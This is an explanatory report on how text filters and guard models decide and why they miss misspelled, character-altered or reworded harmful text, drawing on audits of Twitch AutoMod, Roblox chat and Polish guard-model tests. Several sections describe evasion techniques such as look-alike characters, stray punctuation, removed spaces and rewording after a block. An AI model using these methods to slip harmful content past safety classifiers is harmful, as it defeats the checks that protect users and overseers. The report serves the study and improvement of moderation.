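# Why text filters miss disguised language: verse, misspelling, slang, dialect and under-served languages

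## How text filters decide and how their errors are counted

A text filter is a program that judges whether a piece of writing breaks a rule and, if it does, triggers an action such as deleting the text, issuing a warning, sending the text to a human reviewer or blocking a chatbot's reply. Social media companies, game studios, forum operators and chatbot developers use filters because people write far more than other people could check. The rules cover such things as threats, hate speech, sexual content and instructions for crime. A filter can go wrong by flagging a harmless text, which is a false positive, or by letting a harmful one through, which is a miss. How often it makes each error depends a good deal on how it decides whether a text breaks a rule.

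### One sentence through three filters

A word list, the oldest kind of filter, flags any text that contains a listed string or pattern. If the operator has listed "kill", the filter flags the harmless sentence "You killed it on stage last night" because "killed" contains those four letters, regardless of the rest of the sentence. It would flag "skills" for the same reason.

A semantic classifier is a model trained to score a text's harmfulness from a learned representation of its meaning. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes two small classifiers for Polish that work in the usual way. Each first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,001 tokens in the smaller Bielik Guard). Common words mostly stay whole, while rare or misspelled words tend to be split into pieces. The model then replaces each token with an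 embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training so that tokens used in similar ways get similar numbers. Successive layers combine these lists, so "killed" gets different numbers beside "on stage" than beside "in the crash".

The last layer of the smaller Bielik Guard takes a representation of 768 numbers, *h*, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the products and a constant (*z* = *w*·*h* + *b*). It then converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−*z*). It does this once for each of five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Suppose a classifier of this type computes *z* = −2.2 for hate in the example sentence. The score is then about 0.10. If the filter flags only texts that score above a threshold of 0.5, the sentence passes.

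More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts, and Wróbel and colleagues trained the models to predict the percentage of raters who had put a text in each category. The score is an estimate of that percentage. Testing required a yes-or-no answer, so they counted a text as harmful when at least 60% of its raters agreed, and judged the filter against the raters' vote.

Some systems can send a prompt to review instead of flagging or passing it. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a filter for Bangla that refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if the classifier is too unsure, meaning that its most probable label has a probability of 0.55 or less. A prompt with 0.40 for "unsafe" and 0.50 for its most probable label would therefore go to review. The filter also has a stricter setting that lowers the first threshold to 0.35,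 which would make it refuse the same prompt.

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a request or reply breaks a safety policy. It typically takes the text of the policy along with the message, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category of the violation. Given a rule about violent threats and the example sentence, which is praise, it should output "safe". Because the model generates its verdict as a token with a probability, an operator can also use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it.

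Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, established this design, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), and ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard follow it. The design lets an operator change the policy without retraining the model. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026) describe guard models with a built-in list of risks that the operator can narrow, extend or replace when using the model, whereas a classifier like Bielik Guard has a fixed set of outputs. However, these guard models need more computing power. The *Distillation Recipe* puts current ones at 1 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), too many to run quickly without graphics processors, while Bielik Guard has 124 million. Some are larger, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which *CourtGuard* (2026) tests and which has 20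 billion.

### Where filters sit, and what runs in 2026

A filter on a social platform examines a post when it is submitted or afterwards, and either acts on it or passes it to a person. With a chatbot, an input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the reply, often while the model is still producing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both kinds of classifier around Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. When one of them fires, the request can go to a less capable model instead. A block may come before the reply starts or partway through, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how this timing affects the customer's bill.

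All three kinds of filter remain in use. Games, chat rooms and forums still use word lists, which are cheap and easy to inspect. Jigsaw, a Google unit, will shut down its toxicity classifier Perspective API, one of the best-known standalone classifiers, after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for such a tool has fallen.

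Large platforms are moving moderation to language models. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that such models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). This figure does not show how accurate the systems are in each language. Employees complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.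 Both accounts come from inside the company, and an average over all languages could improve even if results in the smaller ones got worse.

### A filter's decision and a chatbot's refusal

A chatbot can also decline a request without a filter, because its developer has trained it to turn down such requests. This is a refusal, and from the outside it can be hard to distinguish from a filter's block. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's programming interface labels both "refusal", although a further field can show which classifier fired. The testing tool of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, records a block by a safety classifier as "content_filter".

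Many studies of unusual language send texts to a chatbot and count how often it refuses. This count measures the effect of the chatbot's own training or, if a filter was running unnoticed, the combined effect of the training and the filter. A separate filter is trained on different data, usually uses a smaller model, and has its own threshold. Refusal rates are therefore only indirect evidence of how filters behave. A filter may block a request that the chatbot would have answered, or pass one that the chatbot then refuses.

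### Surface form, function and mismatched generalisation

The surface form of a message is its words, spelling, language and style. Its function is what it does, such as threaten, instruct, joke or report. "You killed it on stage last night" has a violent verb in its surface form, but its function is praise. A word list checks only surface form. Developers want classifiers and guard models to respond to function, but these models learn from examples, and in ordinary examples surface form usually indicates function. Most threats, for instance, contain threatening words, so a model can score well on such examples by relying mainly on the words.

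One remedy is to break the link in the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, describes harmless prompts that resemble a harmful one in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent. Testers use contrast cases on the same principle.

A model can understand text in an unusual form even when its safety training does not extend to that form. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this problem mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes it to a difference in training data. A language model learns its general abilities from a very large, varied body of text and its safety behaviour from a much smaller one, so the safety behaviour tends to fit patterns particular to the smaller set.

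Wei and colleagues were writing about chatbots, but filters seem open to the same fault, since the models underneath Bielik Guard had learned Polish in general before they were trained on a few thousand labelled texts. A filter much smaller than the chatbot it protects may also simply be unable to interpret a text that the chatbot can. That failure may need a different remedy.

### How a threshold trades one error for the other

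Suppose a classifier scores seven messages. The three harmful ones get 0.90, 0.55 and 0.40, and the four harmless ones get 0.60, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Threshold | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold gets all seven right, because the scores of the two groups overlap. AUC ("area under the curve") measures that overlap without depending on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here the harmful message scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless message, so the AUC is 0.75. Wróbel and colleagues report AUCs of 0.988 for sexual content and 0.919 for hate in their own tests of the smaller Bielik Guard. They think the figure for hate is lower because raters' judgements of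 it are subjective and depend on context.

The first version of Bielik Guard flagged text about crime too readily, so the developers recalibrated the threshold for that category. On 3,000 real prompts, the smaller model's false positives fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the share it caught fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. The developers accepted this loss because they reasoned that people who see too many false alarms lose trust and may turn the filter off. AUC on the toxic set also fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.959. Changing a threshold does not affect AUC, so the two versions must also assign somewhat different scores.

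Meta moved in the same direction in early 2025, when it raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some of them off and in some cases required several layers of review before removing content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

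For Fable 5, Anthropic made the opposite choice and set the classifiers to fire even on requests that were probably benign, a "safety margin" that accepts more false positives in return for fewer misses. It retrained the biology classifier in August 2026, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Retraining can change how a classifier ranks texts, so in principle it can reduce both false positives and misses, which moving the threshold cannot do. It is hard to judge whether retraining did so here, because Anthropic also deliberately let more requests through, and it says about misses only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content.

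### Why most flags can be wrong

Error rates look different once harmful messages are rare. Imagine 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It makes 900 correct flags and misses 100 messages. One per cent of the 999,000 harmless messages is 9,990, so it raises 10,890 flags in all, and about 8% of them are right. That last figure is the filter's precision. With *p* for the harmful share of all messages, *r* for the share of harm that the filter catches and *f* for the share of harmless messages that it flags,

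precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 45% of the messages were harmful, roughly the proportion in Bielik Guard's labelled data, the same filter would have a precision of about 99%. High precision on a test set with many harmful messages is therefore poor evidence of precision on ordinary traffic, where nearly all messages are harmless.

Wróbel and colleagues ran several filters on those 3,000 real prompts, a random sample from Polish users of chatbots. Their percentages translate into these counts:

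| Filter | Flags | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard (smaller) | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.65% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.36% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.82% |

The winning filter's developers made this comparison. Annotators judged each filter by its own definition of harm, so Bielik Guard's 66 correct flags and Qwen3Guard's 66 may be on different prompts. No one labeled the prompts that every filter passed, so each filter's total number of misses is unknown. Still, the lowest precision in the table is close to the 8% in the invented example, and it belongs to a guard model that developers actually use.

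Harm on the big platforms is about as rare as the example assumes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. It also gives a precision of about 91% for removals on Facebook. To match that precision in the example, a filter working alone that caught 90% of the harm could wrongly flag only about 9 harmless messages in every 100,000. But Meta's figure covers a whole process, which can include several layers of review between a classifier's score and a removal.

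Precision also doesn't show how many people the mistakes affect. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), but 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Meta therefore also counts wrong removals, and its *False Positive Volume* notes that this number rises with the amount of enforcement even when precision stays the same. Social Media Today's coverage of Meta's figures made the converse point that removing far less leads to fewer mistakes, even if a platform's filters are no better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

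## Word lists and string matching

The way a word list compares strings determines which innocent messages it catches and which harmful ones it misses.

### Exact, substring and pattern matching

Exact matching splits a message into words and flags it if any word is identical to an entry on a word list. If the list contains "kill", it flags "These boots kill my feet" but misses a threat that uses "killing". Substring matching also finds the entry inside longer words, so it catches "killing" but also flags "skills".

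A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of strings. The expression `\bkill(s|ed|ing)?\b` matches "kill", "kills", "killed" and "killing". Each `\b` stands for the edge of a word, the bars mean "or", and the question mark makes the ending optional. The word edges keep the expression from matching "skills", but it still flags "You killed it on stage last night" and misses any threat that doesn't use the verb.

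Some filters also flag near matches, which they find by counting the single-character changes that turn one string into another. Allowing one change catches many typing errors in "kill", but one change also turns "kill" into "will", "bill" or "kiln". Unless the operator made an exception for "will", the filter would flag a large part of ordinary English conversation.

When a filter flags innocent text because of the letters it contains, the error is known as the Scunthorpe problem. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Filters that replace words instead of blocking them have turned "classic" into "clbuttic". In 2008, the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because its filter compared sounds and the name sounded like an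 obscenity. In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium cited automatic filters as a main reason for renaming a god in its Cthulhu products.

Filters that match only whole words still block innocent text. In 2024 Facebook deactivated the page of CP Teens UK, a cerebral palsy charity, for a year because "CP" is also an abbreviation for child sexual abuse material. The usual remedy is a list of exceptions, which works well for "Scunthorpe" because the name has no harmful use. An exception for "CP" would restore the charity's page but also allow posts that use the abbreviation to refer to abuse material.

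### What a longer list does

Suppose the moderator of a forum about a detective novel wants to hide spoilers. Three messages give the ending away: "The butler did it", "The butler is guilty" and "Watch whoever pours the wine". Three others are harmless: "The butler has the best lines", "I feel guilty for reading so late" and "Is the film any good?"

| Entries on the list | False positives | Misses |
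|---|---|---|
| "butler did it" | 0 | 2 |
| the same, plus "guilty" | 1 | 1 |
| the same, plus "guilty" and "butler" | 2 | 1 |

The spoiler about the wine passes every version. The moderator could add "wine" after seeing it, but that would flag talk about dinner, and the next reader might mention the tray instead.

Adding an entry to any word list can never remove a false positive, because the longer list still flags everything the shorter one did. It can catch additional harmful messages only if they contain the new entry. Operators usually start with words that have few innocent uses. The words they add later tend to be more ambiguous, so they bring more false positives for each harmful message they catch.

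### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Few large platforms now rely on a word list alone. Twitch, a live video service, gives streamers AutoMod, a tool that holds suspect chat messages for review. Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven* reported that over 80% of channels use it. Twitch says that AutoMod uses machine learning, but an outside audit found that it behaves much like a word list.

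For that audit, reported in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) opened channels that only they could see. One automated account posted comments, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third collected AutoMod's notices of held messages, including the fragment that had triggered each one. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, generally with the filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting. Follow-up runs brought the total to about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025.

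| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, implied hate) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (Twitter posts) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, which is no better than guessing. The overall figure of 22% depends on the mix of datasets, two of which consist of implied hate. AutoMod would probably catch more in a chat where most of the abuse consisted of slurs. The strictness setting made little difference. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the weakest active setting caught 5.3% and the strongest caught 6.4%.

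Several follow-up tests suggest that AutoMod relies heavily on slurs. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to search the messages AutoMod had missed for swear words, and it found none in 89.8% of them. By contrast, about 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod had flagged contained profanity. The researchers then took 110 offensive messages without slurs that AutoMod had missed, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. Twitch blocked all 110. Adding a slur was therefore enough to trigger a block, although the slurs also made the messages more offensive, so a filter based on meaning might have rated them as worse too.

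The test of harmless messages is harder to explain away. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, use them in educational, supportive or neutral sentences, including one saying that LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, even though Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering, as it can be when a group has reclaimed a word. These percentages are far above the 16% in the table because every sentence contained a phrase likely to trigger the filter. They show how AutoMod treats such phrases but give little indication of how much ordinary chat it blocks.

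Small changes in spelling got most phrases past AutoMod. The researchers tested 50 sensitive phrases in their normal form and with six kinds of alteration that people could still read. AutoMod caught every phrase in its normal form, but only 42% with the alteration it handled best and 4% or less with two others. It did much better on a few frequent and highly offensive slurs, which it caught in nearly every altered form. This may be because Twitch put more work into variants of those words, though an outside test can't show how.

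Some messages disappeared before AutoMod could act on them. Most contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that a service-wide blocklist had removed them. This early filtering accounted for 37.4% of the anti-Black hate that Twitch caught in two of the datasets, compared with 6.1% of the anti-Jewish and 8.6% of the anti-Muslim hate. Such a list protects a group more if the operator has included the slurs that people use against that group.

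The audit covered only English hate speech, mostly in single messages. To test the effect of context, the researchers mixed 100 hateful messages with 100 harmless ones, and AutoMod blocked the same 35 it had blocked when they sent the hateful ones alone. The test channels had no human moderators, who on a real channel might release a wrongly held message or remove one that AutoMod had missed. Shukla and colleagues informed Twitch before publication, and their paper includes no reply from the company.

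### The study of Roblox chat

A study of Roblox could show how people respond to being blocked, which the Twitch audit could not because its messages were not part of real conversations. Roblox is a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children. Its filter replaces forbidden text with a row of "#" signs, and Roblox says the filter uses AI to take account of context.

For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded the chat window in four popular games, because Roblox offers no way to download chat. They used public servers for players aged 9+ and 13+. They converted 336 hours of video from 2024 and 2025 into text with character-recognition software, which recovered about 92% of the lines in a hand-transcribed sample. This produced 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked all or part of 88,273 messages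 (4.3%).

The researchers saw the chat only after filtering and could not read the text masked with "#" signs, so the study can't show how many of those 88,273 messages were harmless. It also doesn't give the share of harmful messages that the filter missed, because calculating that requires knowing how many harmful messages it masked.

The study does show that a good deal of unsafe chat got through. Kaushik and Hasan divided the chat into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines, and two annotators labelled a random 2,000 of them. They judged 287 of the 1,967 English conversations, or about 15%, to be unsafe. This is the closest the study comes to a rate, but it counts whole conversations, each of which might be unsafe because of a single line.

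To find examples in the rest, the researchers used an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b. On the labelled sample, it had found 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only about a third of its flags were right. The paper reports that the model marked 7,254 conversations unsafe, although a separate breakdown lists 5,208 in the most serious class. People then reviewed 440 and confirmed 322. They rejected 41 of the 80 flags for sexual content, possibly in part because the model's instructions listed talk about being gay or lesbian under that heading.

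The confirmed cases included bullying, threats, hate speech, requests for personal details and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* (2026) calls grooming the most common pattern in the reviewed sample. But the researchers reviewed each category until they stopped finding new patterns, so the size of a category in that sample is weak evidence of how common it is on Roblox. In the model's counts, profanity and bullying were both more common than grooming.

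The filter handled isolated swear words well and sometimes masked whole phrases, which a list of single words would not do. It was much weaker when the harm built up over several messages. A question about someone's age, another about which apps they use and a suggestion to meet may each look ordinary, and a word list could not distinguish them from the same messages between school friends.

Kaushik and Hasan also read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose chat Roblox had masked at least seven times. After a block, many of these users reworded or respelled the message, used substitute expressions, spread the meaning over several lines or tried variants until one passed. A few users produced most of the masked messages. Because the researchers chose users who had been blocked repeatedly, the study can't show how common this behaviour is among players in general.

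Kaushik and Hasan were still reporting their findings to Roblox when they wrote the paper, which includes no reply from the company. Roblox had changed the filter in the meantime. In March 2026 it announced that it would rewrite some rude messages in politer language instead of masking them, and that the upgraded filter recognised more variants of banned words, according to ARY News' *Roblox launches AI chat filter to rephrase offensive language* (2026). In the company's early tests, missed attempts to share personal information fell by a factor of 20, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox launches AI-powered chat system that automatically rephrases inappropriate messages*.

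A reduction by a factor of 20 is hard to interpret without the starting rate. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) gives a detection rate of up to 98% for such attempts in English. If the two figures measure the same thing, the old filter missed about 40% of them. Neither figure covers bullying or grooming, and no independent study has repeated the recordings with the new filter.

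### Why platforms keep lists

Speed and cost are the main reasons for using word lists. Roblox checks an average of 6 billion chat messages a day, or about 69,000 a second, according to the Entertainment Software Association, a trade body for the games industry. A program can compare a message with thousands of list entries in a single pass over its characters, while even a small classifier like Bielik Guard has to run each message through its whole network.

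Kaushik and Hasan therefore recommend using regular expressions and near matching, with regularly updated collections of slang, to handle variants of known words, and using language models mainly for serious cases such as grooming. They think string matching might do better than language models on altered spellings, but they did not test this. Their proposal would also need a check on false positives, because many ordinary words are one letter away from a listed one.

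Operators also value lists because they can explain each decision. A moderator can see which entry matched, tell the user, and delete the entry if it was a mistake, whereas correcting a classifier may require new training data. Twitch lets streamers add their own blocked terms, and its machine-learning filter, AutoMod, offers part of the same benefit by highlighting the fragment that caused a message to be held. But knowing which string matched doesn't settle whether the message broke a rule. Shukla and colleagues also point out that when a streamer allows a phrase after a wrong block, people who use it to abuse others can use it too.

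Explanations also help people who want to get around the filter. When "#" signs replace a single word, honest players can see what to rephrase, but the persistent users on Roblox could also see which word the filter had blocked.

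## Misspellings and altered characters in learned classifiers

Semantic classifiers and guard models, like word lists, start from characters, and one wrong letter can produce very different tokens. Developers nevertheless expect these models to depend less on spelling than word lists do, because the models classify text by meaning.

### From an extra letter to a different score

Most people would read "Helllo" as a greeting, and some wouldn't notice the third "l". *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reviews research showing that people can read long sentences accurately even when the letters inside the words are out of order. Replacing a letter with a similar-looking character, as in "cl0sed", hardly affects comprehension either.

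Altered spelling also seems to make little difference to how people judge harm. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) had ten people rate 200 comments, half of them toxic. Each person saw either the original or an altered version. The original got the higher toxicity rating for only 14% of the comments, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

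A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can turn a misspelled word into different tokens from the correct spelling. BERT, a Google language model that underlies many classifiers, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Its tokeniser takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then does the same with what remains. It keeps "hello" whole because that word is in the vocabulary, but splits "helllo" into "hell" and "lo", an example from *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

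Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers instead of hundreds, and that a classifier simply averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a message. With invented numbers, the extra letter could have this effect:

| Message | Embeddings of its tokens | Average | Score for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| hello | hello (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.08 |
| helllo | hell (0.8, 0.1), lo (0.2, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.15) | 0.67 |

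The classifier multiplies the first number by 4 and the second by −2, adds the results and subtracts 1. This gives *z* = −2.4 for "hello" and *z* = 0.7 for "helllo", which the usual formula converts to the scores in the table. At a threshold of 0.5, the misspelled greeting is a false positive. A misspelling can also cause a miss, because it replaces a harmful word's usual token with pieces that may have harmless associations.

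Real classifiers also consider context, so "how are you" after "helllo" may bring the score back down. But Kurita and colleagues point out that small changes in spelling can shift embeddings greatly and unpredictably. Swapping two letters changes one word's embedding quite differently from another's, so a model can't learn a single correction for all swaps.

The tokeniser's vocabulary also matters. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares language models with different tokenisers, found that models tend to be more vulnerable to single-character errors when their tokenisers keep whole words together than when they use smaller pieces. If a tokeniser split the correctly spelled "hello" into "hel" and "lo", at least "lo" would remain after the extra letter was added.

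### Tests from 2020 to 2023

Kurita and colleagues tested a BERT classifier on toxic Wikipedia comments. It caught 91.4% of them in the original spelling, 88.2% when the researchers added repeated harmless phrases, and only 60.8% when they instead altered the characters of words associated with toxicity. Altering characters reduced AUC much less, from 0.974 to 0.911, so most altered toxic comments still scored above most harmless ones, but many had dropped below a threshold chosen on unaltered text.

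*On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) tested four learned classifiers, including Google's Perspective API, and a word list. On unaltered tweets, these caught between 54% and 69% of the offensive ones. Replacing some characters with visually similar ones reduced that share by 37 percentage points on average. Using a program to replace whole words with others that people use in similar ways reduced it by 11 to 46 points. Some of that second drop may reflect changes in the tweets' meaning rather than faults in the classifiers. When people compared 50 tweets from another dataset with their reworded versions, they judged that only 62% had kept their full meaning.

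Wang and colleagues tested commercial moderation software in 2023. Annotators first examined 2,000 messages, mostly from collections of abuse and spam, and judged 1,476 to be toxic. They thought the writers of 121 of these, about 8%, had deliberately altered them to avoid a filter. The researchers then based a metamorphic test on the alterations they found. Such a test checks how a program's output changes when its input changes in a known way. They took toxic messages that the software flagged, altered them without changing the meaning, and counted how many it no longer flagged.

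With the alteration that each product handled worst, Google's Perspective missed 83.9% of messages, Huawei's software missed 82.5% and Baidu's missed about half. In these messages, the program had changed every word that appeared on a list of typical toxic words. It found far fewer errors when it changed only half of those words.

When messages had stray punctuation marks inside words, Baidu's software missed none of them and Huawei's missed at most 2.2%, while Perspective missed 57.1% of the abusive ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to cleaning rules that run before the classifier, and cite a Baidu patent for removing such symbols. Those rules helped much less when the extra character was an ordinary letter. Baidu's software then missed up to 49.3% of messages and Huawei's up to 63.5%, depending on the type of content.

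### Guard models since 2025

Guard models may cope better with misspellings than these classifiers because they are much larger and have learned from web text full of typing errors. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises earlier tests of language models on misspelled text and describes GPT-4 as approaching human resilience. However, those tests covered tasks such as translation, and a model that understands a misspelled text may still fail to recognise that it breaks a policy, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation.

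Few studies have tested guard models on misspellings specifically. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) found significant weaknesses in four commercial moderation classifiers, but one of its methods used a language model to alter the text, so its results don't isolate the effect of misspellings. Sperduti and Moreo report that research on handling misspellings has declined since large language models appeared, probably because experiments with these models are expensive.

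Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *PL-Guard*. They assembled 900 Polish texts, most of them chatbot answers, and 700 of the 900 were harmful. They made a second version of each text with 1 to 20 random errors, including keyboard slips, missing or extra letters, lost accents and the kind of mistakes software makes when reading scanned pages.

Each model's score is its macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall, the share of harmful texts caught, into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "unsafe" and the F1 for "safe". A model that labelled every text unsafe would score 0.438 here, and a perfect one would score 1.

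| Model | Original texts | Texts with errors |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on the researchers' Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, with translated training data added | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o-mini, given one example per category | 0.847 | 0.805 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1, given one example per category | 0.841 | 0.542 |

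The most robust model, a Polish relative of BERT called HerBERT, was also one of the smallest. Krasnodębska and colleagues credit its success to specialising in Polish, but it also had the advantage of training on texts from the same collection as the test. Good results on this test don't guarantee good results in use, since HerBERT-PL-Guard, the version they released, had a precision of only about 32% on the real Polish prompts in Wróbel and colleagues' comparison.

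The macro F1 of GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, fell far more than that of any guard model. Macro F1 can't show whether the model missed more harmful texts or flagged more safe ones. Each text contained a random mixture of errors, so the overall scores also can't show which type of error lowered them.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on each type of alteration separately, although the task was to recognise what a user wants from a voice assistant, not to detect harm. It reports that typing errors reduced accuracy the most. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, removing punctuation made almost no difference and changing everything to lower case made none. Qwen2-7B, the most accurate model on clean text, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy from typing errors as its successor,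 Qwen2.5-7B. A developer choosing a model for a filter therefore can't infer its robustness from its accuracy on clean text.

### Normalisation and spelling correction

Normalisation is meant to undo alterations before the text reaches the classifier. The first step usually relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode can encode what readers see as the same character in several ways. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and Latin letters have a second, wider set for use in East Asian text. Unicode's normalisation rules convert such variants to a common form, so "ｈｅｌｌｏ" becomes "hello". The rules are fast and the same everywhere, but they can change the meaning. The strictest version, for example, turns "5²" into "52".

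Unicode normalisation does not change the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", since they are different letters despite looking identical. Replacing it requires a separate table of look-alikes. Rusert and colleagues used a simpler method based on Unicode's official character names. For example, "ȃ" is named "Latin small letter a with inverted breve", so their program replaced it with "a". This reduced the average loss caused by look-alike characters from 37 points to 7.

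They also tested changes in spacing. Classifiers that already used word segmentation, which works out where words begin and end, lost little. A classifier without it lost 64 points when the researchers removed all spaces and inserted a positive word. Adding segmentation cut that loss to 33 points. These figures cover only offensive tweets, so they don't show whether the cleaning caused more false positives. Neither step can recover the original word when a writer replaces one ordinary word with another.

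A spelling corrector typically finds words that are not in its dictionary, lists dictionary words that are one or two changes away, and picks the one that best fits the sentence. Kurita and colleagues note that an altered word can be an ordinary word, such as "duck". A corrector that checks one word at a time will accept it, so a good corrector must consider context even when a word is spelled correctly.

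Correcting heavy alterations is hard even for large models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, altered harmless Korean sentences in several ways at once and asked four language models to restore them. All four did poorly with instructions alone, and five worked examples helped only a little. Training on pairs of altered and original sentences improved the three open models more, though GPT-4.1 still did best overall. Using a corrector also means running a second model on every message, and any mistakes the corrector makes carry over to the classifier.

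Some of those mistakes happen when a corrector treats unfamiliar text as faulty. A corrector that doesn't recognise Kiel, a German city and a surname, could turn "We are going to Kiel" into "We are going to kill". It could also turn the Scots "hame" ("home") into "name" or "shame". Sperduti and Moreo point out that a language may have no single standard to correct towards, as with "labor" and "labour", and that normalisation can remove dialect features that carry information.

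Mapping characters does similar damage in other languages. Rusert and colleagues' method would turn the Polish word "sąd" ("court") into "sad" ("orchard"). Krasnodębska and colleagues included lost accents among the errors they added to make their test harder, so an operator who strips accents from Polish text may also make the guard model's task harder. In Russian, "сор" means "litter", but a table of look-alike characters would turn it into the English word "cop".

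An operator can limit this damage by mapping characters only in words that mix alphabets, but the filter will then miss some alterations. The operator can also score both the original and the normalised text and flag the message if either score is above the threshold. This catches harm that normalisation has hidden, but the message about Kiel remains a false positive.

### Training on altered text

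Developers can train the classifier to handle misspelled and altered text instead of cleaning the input first. They copy some of the training texts, alter the copies with a program, keep the original labels, and train it on both sets. Running the classifier then takes no more computation than before.

Wang and colleagues did this with a BERT classifier for abusive language. They added 300 altered messages that it had missed to its training data, and tested it again with the same types of alteration. The table gives the share of altered messages that it missed:

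| Alteration | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking characters | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Extra characters | 56.1% | 2.5% |
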